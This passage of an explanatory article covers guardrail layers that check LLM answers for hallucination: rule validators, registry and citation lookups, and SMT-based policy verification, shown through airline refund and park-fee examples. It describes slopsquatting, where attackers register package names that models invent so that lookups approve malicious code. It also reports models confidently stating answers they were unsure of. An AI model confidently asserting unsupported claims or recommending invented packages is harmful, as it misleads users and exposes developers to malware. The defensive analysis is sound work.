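# Guardrail layers against hallucination in language models: logic validators and knowledge-based correction

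## What is a guardrail layer, and why check after the model has answered?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Most of what current models write is correct, but some of it is false or made up, in the same fluent and confident tone. Researchers call this hallucination. A guardrail layer is software outside the model that checks an answer before a person or another program relies on it. It can release the answer, correct it, withhold it or pass it to a human. Companies also use guardrails against toxic language and leaks of private data. Guardrails against hallucination compare the answer with formal rules or with data that the operator trusts.

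*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates errors of factuality, which are false claims about the world, from errors of faithfulness, which are departures from the source the model was given. A model makes a factuality error if it names Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the moon. If it summarises an article on the approval of an Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it, the error is one of faithfulness. An answer can have either fault without the other. A chatbot that repeats an outdated price list word for word is faithful to its source but wrong, and a summary can be unfaithful because it adds a true fact missing from the article. A guardrail needs reliable data about the world to catch factuality errors, but only the source to catch faithfulness errors. Anthropic makes a similar division when it tests its Claude models,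 with separate results for factual and input hallucinations.

Both faults count as hallucination only when the model presents the output as correct. A reply of "I don't know" may be unhelpful, but it is not a hallucination.

### One refund question

Suppose an airline gives a full refund if the passenger cancels within 24 hours of buying the ticket and the flight is at least seven days away. A customer who bought a ticket last night for a flight in five days asks the airline's chatbot whether they can cancel now for a full refund. The correct answer is no, because the flight is too soon. Cossio lists a similar real case, in which a chatbot's wrong refund information cost both the customer and the airline money.

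The model's training ended long before the question arrived. The model learned from a large amount of text that airlines tend to refund tickets cancelled within a day. That pattern comes from many airlines at many dates, and nothing in it is specific to this airline. This kind of training rewards likely continuations, so the model tends towards truth only where the true continuation is also the likely one.

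Retrieval is meant to fill the gap. A search component finds the best-matching passages in the airline's documents and adds them to the model's input. This can fail in two ways. The search may return last year's policy, or the one for business fares, and the model then answers faithfully from the wrong page. The search may also return the right passage but the model misreads it, so that it uses the 24 hours and leaves out the condition about seven days.

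The next step is decoding, which turns the model's probabilities into words. Suppose the airline's payment system expects a record with a "refund due" field that must be either "true" or "false". Under constrained decoding, a program rules out every continuation that would break the format at each step, and the model chooses among the rest. Both "true" and "false" fit the format, so constrained decoding ensures that the payment system can read the record but doesn't check whether the airline owes the refund.

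Training, retrieval and constrained decoding are generation-time safeguards, which act before or while the model writes its answer. The guardrail layer acts afterwards, when there is a finished claim to test, in this case that a refund is due. It looks up the booking, finds that the purchase was made 14 hours ago and departure is in five days, and applies the refund rule. The purchase falls within the 24-hour limit, but departure is less than seven days away, so the second condition fails and the claim contradicts the policy.

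Checking after the model has answered is useful mainly because testing one definite claim is a narrower job than answering an open question, and the test can rely on something other than the model's own judgement. But the check depends on someone writing the rules correctly and keeping them current. For example, a guardrail that still uses last year's policy will approve an answer based on that policy, even if the policy has since changed.

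### Could better training make the check unnecessary?

Cossio argues that training could not eliminate hallucination, based on a theorem from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The theorem treats a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another such function. Hallucination means the two disagree on at least one question. The proof is a diagonal argument that lists every state the model passes through in training, pairs each state with a question, and defines the true answer to that question as something other than that state's reply. Every state is therefore wrong on at least one question, and variants of the construction make it wrong on infinitely many.

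Cossio concludes that models need outside help such as guardrails and human control. The theorem supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. It shows that one can construct a truth on which the model fails, but it gives no error rate for refund questions or any others people ask. Adding a checker does not automatically avoid the problem, because a model plus a checker is still a program, and the same construction works against the pair. The checker helps only to the extent that it has its own access to the relevant truth, such as the airline's actual rule and the actual booking. This is a sound reason to build guardrails around trusted rules and data, and it does not depend on the theorem.

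### How often strong models still err

The better argument for checking answers is empirical. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The tasks came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted each task six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each variant in a family four times, and the same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

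Part of the drop occurs because small error rates compound. If the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would complete a run of sixteen about 70% of the time. It actually scored 92.4%, because its mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model never solved in six runs, and half from tasks that it solved in some runs but not others. Because of this inconsistency, two of the airline's customers can get different answers to the same question.

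Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label the failures. It classed 8% of wrong answers as cases where the answering model solved a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, and missed the altered detail. The refund mistake is of this type. Most wrong answers also showed no sign of doubt. The labels recorded hedging in 7% of the failed cases for OpenAI's models, 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's.

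These figures are not hallucination rates, though. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only task families the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the sixteen-answer measure. The models worked without search or other tools, and the team kept only tasks that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got wrong. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original tasks right, so a single human is not a gold standard either. The gap between answering correctly once and doing so every time is the finding that applies to customer service.

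Figures on factual error come from the laboratories that build the models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of about two thirds. The score itself is harder to interpret than the fall. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2% around the launch and then changed it back, and quoted two Stanford researchers who complained that the company had not disclosed even the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor in a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI warns, however, that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that the results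 are not error rates for ordinary use.

Newer models do not always give fewer wrong answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had documents to consult, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. How readily a model answers when unsure is partly its developer's choice, and that choice applies to all users. An airline that would rather send a doubtful refund question to a clerk has to arrange that itself, outside the model.

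### What the layer is made of

Cossio divides guardrails into logic validators, factual filters and rule-based fallbacks.

A logic validator tests whether an answer is consistent with itself and with the formal rules of its field. In the simplest case, a calculator rechecks the model's arithmetic. In legal or contractual work, the validator compares the answer with the relevant clauses, much as the airline's guardrail applied the two refund conditions.

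A factual filter compares the claims in an answer with a trusted source, such as a company database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Germany, the filter finds Berlin listed as the capital and either flags the sentence or suggests a correction. Replacing the conflicting claim is called knowledge-based correction. In the refund case, a factual filter would catch a wrong departure date, but it would miss an answer that had every date right and misapplied the rule.

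Rule-based fallbacks determine what the system does after a validator, a low confidence score or a user complaint raises a doubt. The system may refuse to answer, ask the user to clarify, or hand the conversation to a person. Fallbacks don't detect problems themselves, so their value depends on what triggers them.

Cossio then claims that guardrails "enforce hard constraints and provide a safety net" for hallucinations that get past the other safeguards. A hard constraint is a rule with a yes-or-no test that every output must pass, as opposed to a score compared with a threshold. The case for the whole layer depends on this claim, but Cossio cites no data for it, so it should be read as a hypothesis. For the claim to hold, the check must fail on different answers than the model does. A checker that misreads the refund policy in the same way as the chatbot adds work without improving safety.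 The check must also leave correct answers alone often enough for the operator to keep it switched on. Testing the claim therefore means counting both the wrong answers the check misses and the correct answers it blocks or changes.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a wrong answer that the guardrail lets through. A false alarm is a correct answer that it flags, rewrites or withholds. Take an invented batch of 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them wrong:

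| | Guardrail flags | Guardrail releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (rightly released) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the guardrail catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The guardrail cuts the share of wrong answers among those that reach customers from 5% to about 1.2%, but it also holds up more than two good answers for every error it stops.

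Precision depends on the model as well as on the guardrail. Suppose a better model gives only 10 wrong answers in 1,000, and the guardrail still catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. It now stops 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 7%. An unchanged guardrail that was worth using with one model can therefore become a nuisance with a better one.

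The term "false positive" is ambiguous in this literature. It usually means a false alarm, because a "positive" is an answer flagged as an error. Some papers instead treat "valid" as the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker approved, which is a miss. The batch above has 95 false positives under the first convention and 10 under the second. Precision and recall change too. With "valid" as the positive class, precision is 855 of 865, or about 99%, and recall is 855 of 950, or 90%. A paper could therefore accurately report a precision of 30% or 99% for the same guardrail. "Miss" and "false alarm" mean the same thing under both conventions.

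## Which rules can be enforced without exception?

The airline's guardrail compared 14 hours with 24 and five days with seven. Hard constraints are appealing because ordinary code does not get such comparisons wrong. When a hard constraint misses an error or raises a false alarm, it is usually because the code did not have the right numbers or because a correct comparison proved less than the operator thought.

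### Six kinds of rule

Hard constraints on a model's answer fall into roughly six kinds, according to what they test:

| What the rule tests | Example | What a program must extract first | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and data type | "Refund due" is either "true" or "false" | The field | Another program can read the answer |
| Arithmetic | Three tickets at €89 cost €267 | The numbers and the operation that links them | The result follows from those numbers |
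| Ranges, units and dates | The refund is no larger than the fare | A value with its unit or time zone | The value is possible |
| Existence | The court's records contain the cited case | The exact name or number | The register has an entry under that name |
| Agreement with a record | The departure date matches the booking | The claim, and which record it concerns | The answer and the record agree |
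| Exact quotation | The refund policy contains the quoted sentence | The quoted words and their source | The words occur in the source |

The form of the answer mostly determines whether the extraction is certain. If the model fills in a record with named fields, a program can read the amount from the "amount" field without interpretation. If the model writes "you paid €89 for each of the three seats, so €267 will reach you within 7 days", a pattern search can find the numbers but can't identify which one is the price. Some systems use a second language model to do this. The final test still gives a yes-or-no result, but that result can be wrong if the second model misreads the answer.

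Format rules come closest to holding without exception because they concern only the form of the answer. They can still expose some fabrications. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark for tools that check scholarly references and describes an optional first pass that looks only at the form of the identifier, the range of the year and oddities in the author names. This pass adds about 5 percentage points overall and about 18 on the easiest class of errors.

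Redoing the arithmetic shows whether three times 89 is 267, but not whether the fare was €89. The same kind of check works wherever code can calculate what a claim implies. In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala apply it to chemistry, where models write plausible descriptions of molecules that could not exist. A program can compute whether a claimed structure is possible, but a possible structure may still belong to the wrong molecule.

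Range and date rules are also one-sided. A refund larger than the fare is certainly wrong, but a smaller one may be wrong too. Ignoring units or time zones can cause false alarms even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a customer might buy a ticket at 10:00 in Lisbon and cancel 23 and a half hours later in Madrid, where clocks are an hour ahead. A program that ignores time zones would count 24 and a half hours and wrongly report that the customer missed the 24-hour limit.

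*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives an example of a rule that requires agreement with a record. Its system, MEDIC, drafts patients' directions for taking a medicine. It extracts up to nine components, such as the verb and the dosage form, and compares them with the pharmacy's medication catalogue. If the extracted verb is "apply" but the catalogue has "take" for a tablet, MEDIC stops without offering a suggestion. For some drugs, the catalogue has values for only a few of the nine components, so this guardrail cannot check the others.

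A program can easily test quotations because quotation marks show where they begin and end. It standardizes spaces and hyphens, then searches the source for the same words. But suppose the chatbot quotes the airline's policy as offering "a full refund if the passenger cancels within 24 hours of buying the ticket". The quotation passes because those words are in the policy, even though it stops just before the condition about seven days that decides the case.

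Each of these rules can be checked on its own. Rules that depend on one another need a solver that evaluates them together, for example when one exception in a policy cancels another.

### Package names

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can install from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist.

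Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the commercial models. But the best model of 2024 had already reached 3.59%, so the lowest rate had hardly changed. Churilov did not test coding agents that can search for packages themselves, and the four companies behind these models have since released stronger ones. Current agents may therefore try to install invented packages less often than the tested models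 named them.

A registry lookup catches most of these invented names with little computation. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that a "not found" reply is conclusive. The check cannot miss an invented name unless someone has registered it.

But anyone with an email address can register a name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model programming questions, note which packages it invents, and upload malicious code under one of those names. The lookup then succeeds, so the same guardrail approves the same error it used to catch, and a developer who trusts it installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

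The attack works because models often repeat the package names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Lanyado found that models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded a harmless one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. The security firm Aikido traced another invented name, "react-codeshift", to a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first spread through a set of 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents, and agents were trying to run the package before anyone had created it. An Aikido researcher claimed the name in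 January 2026.

Churilov's data allow a rough estimate of how often the lookup fails for this reason. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models invented them in April 2026, someone had registered 25, or about 1%, by early November. At least one of the 25 carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. A plain lookup would still have caught about 99% of the invented names half a year later. This figure is only partly reassuring, because attackers choose which names to register and will prefer the ones that models repeat most. Attackers can also act quickly. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported that attackers had put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models make up.

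A package can also be real and harmless but still the wrong one for the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and has had no release since 2012. The programmer needs "tabula-py" instead.

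A pass therefore shows only that the package met the register's admission rules. A company can instead run the same lookup against a list of packages that its own staff have approved, so that a pass means someone responsible has looked at the code. The lookup will then raise a false alarm for every sound package not yet on the list. Other defences described in *Names Can Hurt* train a classifier on signs such as the number of maintainers, the download rank and the similarity of the name to known packages. These can catch a registered fake, but they produce a score, so the operator has to pick a threshold.

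Even identifying the packages that a piece of code needs is uncertain. Code usually shows its dependencies only through import statements, which name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that supplies it. In Python, for example, the module "yaml" comes from the package PyYAML. Spracklen and colleagues concluded that no method can definitively determine the required packages from a code snippet alone. Only 7% of the model outputs in their study contained explicit install commands, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed.

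Mistakes at this step cause many false alarms, which would make a guardrail block working code. Churilov's earlier versions counted import names as package names and relied on out-of-date package lists. Correcting these and some smaller faults lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and measured a rate of 24.7% for Python. The rate would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python and need no package.

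### References

Unlike a package, which has one exact name, a scholarly reference has a title, authors, a venue, a year and often a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right.

Fabricated references are uncommon in published work, but they are increasing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 from early 2026. Paper mills and deliberate manipulation are also possible causes, so the audit does not prove that a language model wrote every fabricated reference.

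The simplest check is whether the DOI resolves. On HALLMARK's development set of 1,119 references, this caught 21.8% of the bad references and flagged 4.3% of the good ones. A low catch rate is expected because some of the bad references carry the real DOI of a different work. More than half of the valid references in the benchmark also have no DOI, so a missing one is not evidence of fabrication. If 20 of 1,000 references were fabricated, about the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the check would flag about 4 of the 20, along with 42 sound references.

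Searching by title and author in several databases catches far more bad references, but it can raise many more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% of the bad references and flagged 47.8% of the good ones. This was partly because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. GPT-5.1 was already overcautious without lookups, flagging 41.1% of the good references. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed much the same pattern, and its false alarms more than tripled when it had a lookup tool.

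A better design flags a reference only when the sources agree that it is missing or when its details contradict the record. It sends other doubtful cases to a second stage or a person. A two-stage version by Kim and colleagues caught 99.0% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the good ones. However, they developed the first stage alongside the benchmark, and they treat the result as an upper bound.

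Badalova and Mayr's trial of five available tools gives a less flattering picture. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33, and ran the tools on all of them:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

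Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references, and three of the five flagged about half or more. Badalova and Mayr attribute these errors partly to incomplete databases and partly to faulty extraction of references from PDF files. Three documents are a small sample, and the 33 problems include wrong venues and mismatched authors as well as invented references.

Extraction errors can make a citation checker both raise false alarms and miss fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects İlter's own earlier audit of 50 survey papers on language models. The audit reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations led to no publication. For the correction, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations in the original 17.0%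 corresponded to a fabricated reference. Hundreds of these false alarms arose because a faulty search pattern ran past the end of valid DOIs and produced identifiers that did not exist. The original program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

Most of the fabrications İlter did find recombined real elements. One reference had the correct preprint identifier of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. This reference would pass a check that only tests whether the identifier exists. Comparing the cited title and authors with the record should expose it, but İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine references of this type.

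Such comparisons are hard to make strict. Authors drop subtitles, papers change their titles between versions, and names have several spellings, so requiring identical text would flag many good references. İlter's program accepted a title if it was at least 85% similar to the record and its main words had close counterparts there. This is sensible, but comparing a score with a threshold is no longer a hard constraint. An empty search result is not conclusive either. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, found no title match for 239 of 904 references that seemed to cite venues in the field. It classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and some of the reference's details were verifiably made up.

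None of these lookups tests whether the source supports the claim. A chatbot may cite a real judgment about lost luggage as authority for a ticket refund, and the citation will pass because the case is in the court's records. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a framework called CiteTracer separates the two checks, first establishing that the source exists and then whether it supports the statement. The second check requires reading the source, and the result is usually a matter of degree. *Confident but unsupported* notes that in drug safety, an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence.

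### Hard and soft guardrails for drug safety

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects once patients are taking them. It depends on case reports, which someone has to read, translate and summarise. Hakim and colleagues designed guardrails for a language model that translated such reports, and they distinguished hard guardrails from soft ones.

The hard guardrail compares the drug names and side-effect terms in the translation with those in the original report, and flags the translation if a drug appears in only one of the two texts. The soft guardrails estimate uncertainty. One measures how far a submitted document differs from the kind the system was built for, and another marks words where the model's uncertainty was high, for a reviewer to check. The guardrails are divided this way because some errors, such as naming the wrong drug, should never happen, while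 doubtful phrases need human judgement.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, classes this work as a position paper, so the work is better read as a design than as proof of performance. The review still favours narrow tasks of this type over fully autonomous reasoning, partly because the results can be checked against structured reference data.

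The drug-name check is a good candidate for a hard constraint because the source text is available and the vocabulary is limited. It still needs a dictionary to recognise the names in both texts. The check misses new drugs that aren't in the dictionary, and it flags a mismatch when the report uses a brand name and the translation uses the generic name, unless the dictionary links the two. A pass shows only that both texts mention the same drugs. If a patient took ibuprofen for a headache and then reacted badly to amoxicillin, a translation that swaps the two drugs still passes because it contains both names.

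### Writing the rules in a framework

Developers can run such checks within an existing framework. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* compares several. Two widely used ones are Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia.

In Guardrails AI, the developer describes the expected answer as a data structure and attaches validators to its fields. For the refund record, "refund due" would be true or false and "amount" would be a number. Ready-made validators cover common rules, for example that a number lies within a range, a text matches a pattern or a value comes from a fixed list. The maximum refund is the fare on that particular booking, so a range with fixed limits is not enough and the developer writes a custom validator. This is a short Python function that receives the value and extra data such as the fare, and returns a pass or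 a fail. Each validator also has a setting for what to do after a failure, such as raising an error or asking the model again.

NeMo Guardrails organises the same work as a conversation. A configuration file lists the "output rails", steps that run after the model writes its answer and before the user sees it. Each rail can call a Python function that looks up the booking and tests the amount. If the function returns "false", the rail replaces the answer with a refusal.

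Both frameworks also allow a check in which a second language model judges whether the answer is supported. Such a check can look just like a range test in the configuration, so someone has to read what each function does to tell which of the active guardrails are hard constraints.

With a pass-or-fail validator, the developer also has to decide how to treat lookups that time out or return an error. Treating them as failures causes many false alarms during every registry outage, while treating them as passes lets invented names through until the outage ends. Churilov and İlter both used a third outcome for these lookups, because a timeout or error from a registry or database is no evidence that a package or paper is missing.

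## How does a logic validator decide whether an answer follows from the rules?

The airline's refund question can be answered with two comparisons, but most real policies contain caps, exceptions and definitions that affect one another. A logic validator therefore gives the whole set of rules to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds that the policy and the answer cannot both be true, the answer contradicts the policy.

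A solver accepts only formulas, but companies write their policies in ordinary language, so some validators use a language model to translate the text into formal logic, which researchers call autoformalization. One of these validators is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells as part of its guardrail service. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of them AWS employees, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, whose first version appeared in November 2025. AWS has since previewed a related service for the actions of AI agents, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

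### From a policy document to a policy model

AWS builds the formal version of a policy before any customer asks a question. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic. It turns them into variables and rules. A variable has a type, such as true-or-false, a number or a choice from a fixed list, and a description in plain English. Most rules have an if-then form. In SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to, the airline's refund rule could look like this:

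`(=> (and (<= hoursSincePurchase 24) (>= daysToDeparture 7)) refundDue)`

The symbol `=>` means that if the first part holds, so does the second. When the language model writes a malformed rule, the program sends the error back so the model can fix the rule.

Because the model handles each passage separately, it may call the same quantity "hoursSincePurchase" in one place and "ticketAgeHours" in another. The program measures how similar the variables are as text, merges those that seem to mean the same thing, and renames those that share a name but seem to differ in meaning. The merged variables and rules form the policy model, which had 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules for one 274-page document. If the program mistakenly keeps the two names for the ticket's age separate, a rule about one has no effect on the other, and the solver will miss contradictions between them.

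The operator can then review the policy model, though AWS does not require this. An automatic check looks for unused variables and contradictory rules. People who do not know SMT-LIB can read the rules as English sentences, which are generated from fixed templates so that no language model can distort them. The solver can also produce test cases, each with the result that provably follows from the policy model. If someone who knows the policy expects a different result, the error is in the policy model, not in the translation of the test. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a "fidelity report", which links every rule to the statements in the source document that support it.

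### From an answer to a verdict

After the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, the claim to test. They must use the policy model's variables. In the refund case, P would set hoursSincePurchase to 14 and daysToDeparture to 5. If the chatbot wrongly promised a refund, C would be refundDue. A longer answer can produce several pairs of P and C, and the service tests each one.

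AWS calls the variable descriptions the most important factor in this step's accuracy. An employee might write that they have worked somewhere for two years, but the policy counts months. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years to 24 months, or may leave the variable out. AWS recommends stating the unit and the conversion in the description.

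A solver then compares the translations and gives each pair a confidence score. The score is the share of models whose translation entails "if P, then C" without ruling out P. Translations that rule out P don't count because logic treats an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so they would support any conclusion. If all three models produce the same pair, its score is 1.0. If one concludes that no refund is due, the service returns two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, a pair gets a definite verdict only if all three models support it.

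The service compares translations by meaning, so "at least 7" and "not less than 7" count as the same. The comparison can also expose an omission. If two models record both the time of purchase and the departure date, but the third leaves out the date, the third translation means "anyone who bought a ticket 14 hours ago gets a refund". This broad statement entails the narrower one, so the complete translation has the support of all three models. The complete translations do not entail the broad statement, so the incomplete translation scores only 1/3 and the service reports an ambiguity. If all three models leave out the date, they agree perfectly and the omission goes undetected.

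Pairs with enough support go to the solver together with the policy model M. The solver determines whether M, P and C can all be true, and whether M, P and the opposite of C can all be true. These two results give four verdicts:

| Can M, P and C all hold? | Can M, P and not-C all hold? | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid | M and P entail C |
| No | Yes | Invalid | M and P entail not-C |
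| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | Neither C nor not-C follows |
| No | No | Impossible | M entails not-P |

The service tests for "impossible" first because a contradiction entails every statement. If the premises P contradicted the policy model M, together they would entail both C and its negation, and the answer would count as both valid and invalid.

Some text never reaches the logic check. It counts as ambiguous if the models disagree too much, and as untranslatable if the policy model has no variables for it, as with a question about the weather. Text that exceeds the service's processing limits counts as too complex, and AWS advises against exponents and irrational numbers in policies for the same reason. When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst result for any claim. From worst to best, the possible results are ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and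 valid.

The direction of an if-then rule affects the verdict. The refund rule above grants a refund when both conditions hold, but it does not exclude one when they fail. The chatbot's wrong promise to the customer who flies in five days is only satisfiable, because the policy model does not rule out a refund for some other reason. The correct answer, that no refund is due, is also only satisfiable. Adding a second rule that excludes a refund when departure is less than seven days away gives both answers the right verdict.

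In everyday English, "if" often also means "only if", so translating a rule into logic requires choosing between the two readings. An and colleagues give an example in their instructions for a language model that judged answers directly. The policy is "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", and they classify a promise of leave after three months as invalid. A solver would produce the same result only if the formal version of the policy also excluded everyone with less than a year of service.

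### The price of a park visit

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a short policy on park admission. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, in blocks of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth a dollar. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

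A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. The visitor has two main ways to pay:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| After the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 in cash | $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash, together $32.125 |
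| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Credits make the admission itself more expensive, but the visitor buys $15 worth for $9, and the total is about six cents under budget.

All three models translated the exchange the same way. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and the visitor has $35.40. The conclusion is that the park does not let them in. The solver found one scenario without credits in which the conclusion is true and another with 15 credits in which it is false. The verdict was therefore "satisfiable", and the reply did not pass.

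Most people would call the reply wrong, since the visitor can get in by buying credits. The verdict is milder because the policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visit, although the visitor can choose it. The service's logic leaves out the expressions "for every" and "there is some", on the grounds that policies written for people seldom need complicated uses of them. It therefore has no direct way to express that some number of credits would let the visitor afford the park.

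An and colleagues gave the same policy, question and reply to two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the reply was valid. Both classified it as valid. Each correctly calculated the $35.75, then dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount, without calculating what the visit would cost with them. The models interpreted the policy correctly but skipped a calculation that a solver would have performed. One example with two older models is not enough to estimate an error rate.

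The verdict in this example also depends on how one reads the policy. The $35.3375 assumes that "the final expense" is the money the visitor spends, $32.125. If the tax applies to the full admission of $38.125 instead, the visit with 15 credits costs $35.9375, which is more than the visitor has. As long as visitors spend all the credits they buy, no way of paying would then fit the budget, and the chatbot's reply would be valid. The solver would return a definite verdict under either reading. A careful reviewer would also question the variable "finalAdmissionFee" in the output that An and colleagues print. It is 38.125, a pre-tax amount, in the scenario with credits and 35.75, an after-tax amount, in the one without.

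### What the solver proves

A verdict of "valid" means that C is true in every situation where M and P are true. AWS describes this step as mathematically sound. It says that if the rules are right but a result still looks wrong, the translation is the likely cause. The proof does not show that M expresses the company's policy, or that P and C express what the customer and the chatbot wrote.

An and colleagues found a mistake in M when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then later lists exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The language model translated the broad statement and the exception as rules without connecting them, so a passenger refused boarding was both eligible and not eligible for a refund. The validator therefore returned "impossible"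 for the correct answer, that the passenger is eligible, along with the two conflicting rules.

This mistake was easy to find because the policy model contained both rules. If the language model had overlooked the exception, the policy model would have been consistent but wrong. The validator would then have marked the correct answer "invalid" and a chatbot's refusal of the refund "valid", with a proof attached.

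Agreement among the three translators is also weaker evidence than a score of 1.0 suggests. All three read the same variable descriptions, so a misleading description can mislead all of them. An and colleagues name ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits as common sources of wrong translations. Three language models could easily all leave out a time limit that a human reader would take for granted.

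The facts in P come from the conversation, and the solver treats them as true. If a customer misremembers when they bought the ticket, the service can prove that a refund follows from the wrong date. The operator has to supply the booking data separately, as the airline's guardrail did when it looked up the purchase.

A "valid" verdict also covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise next to the verdict, but the operator's software has to check that list.

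### Does the formula mean what the text means?

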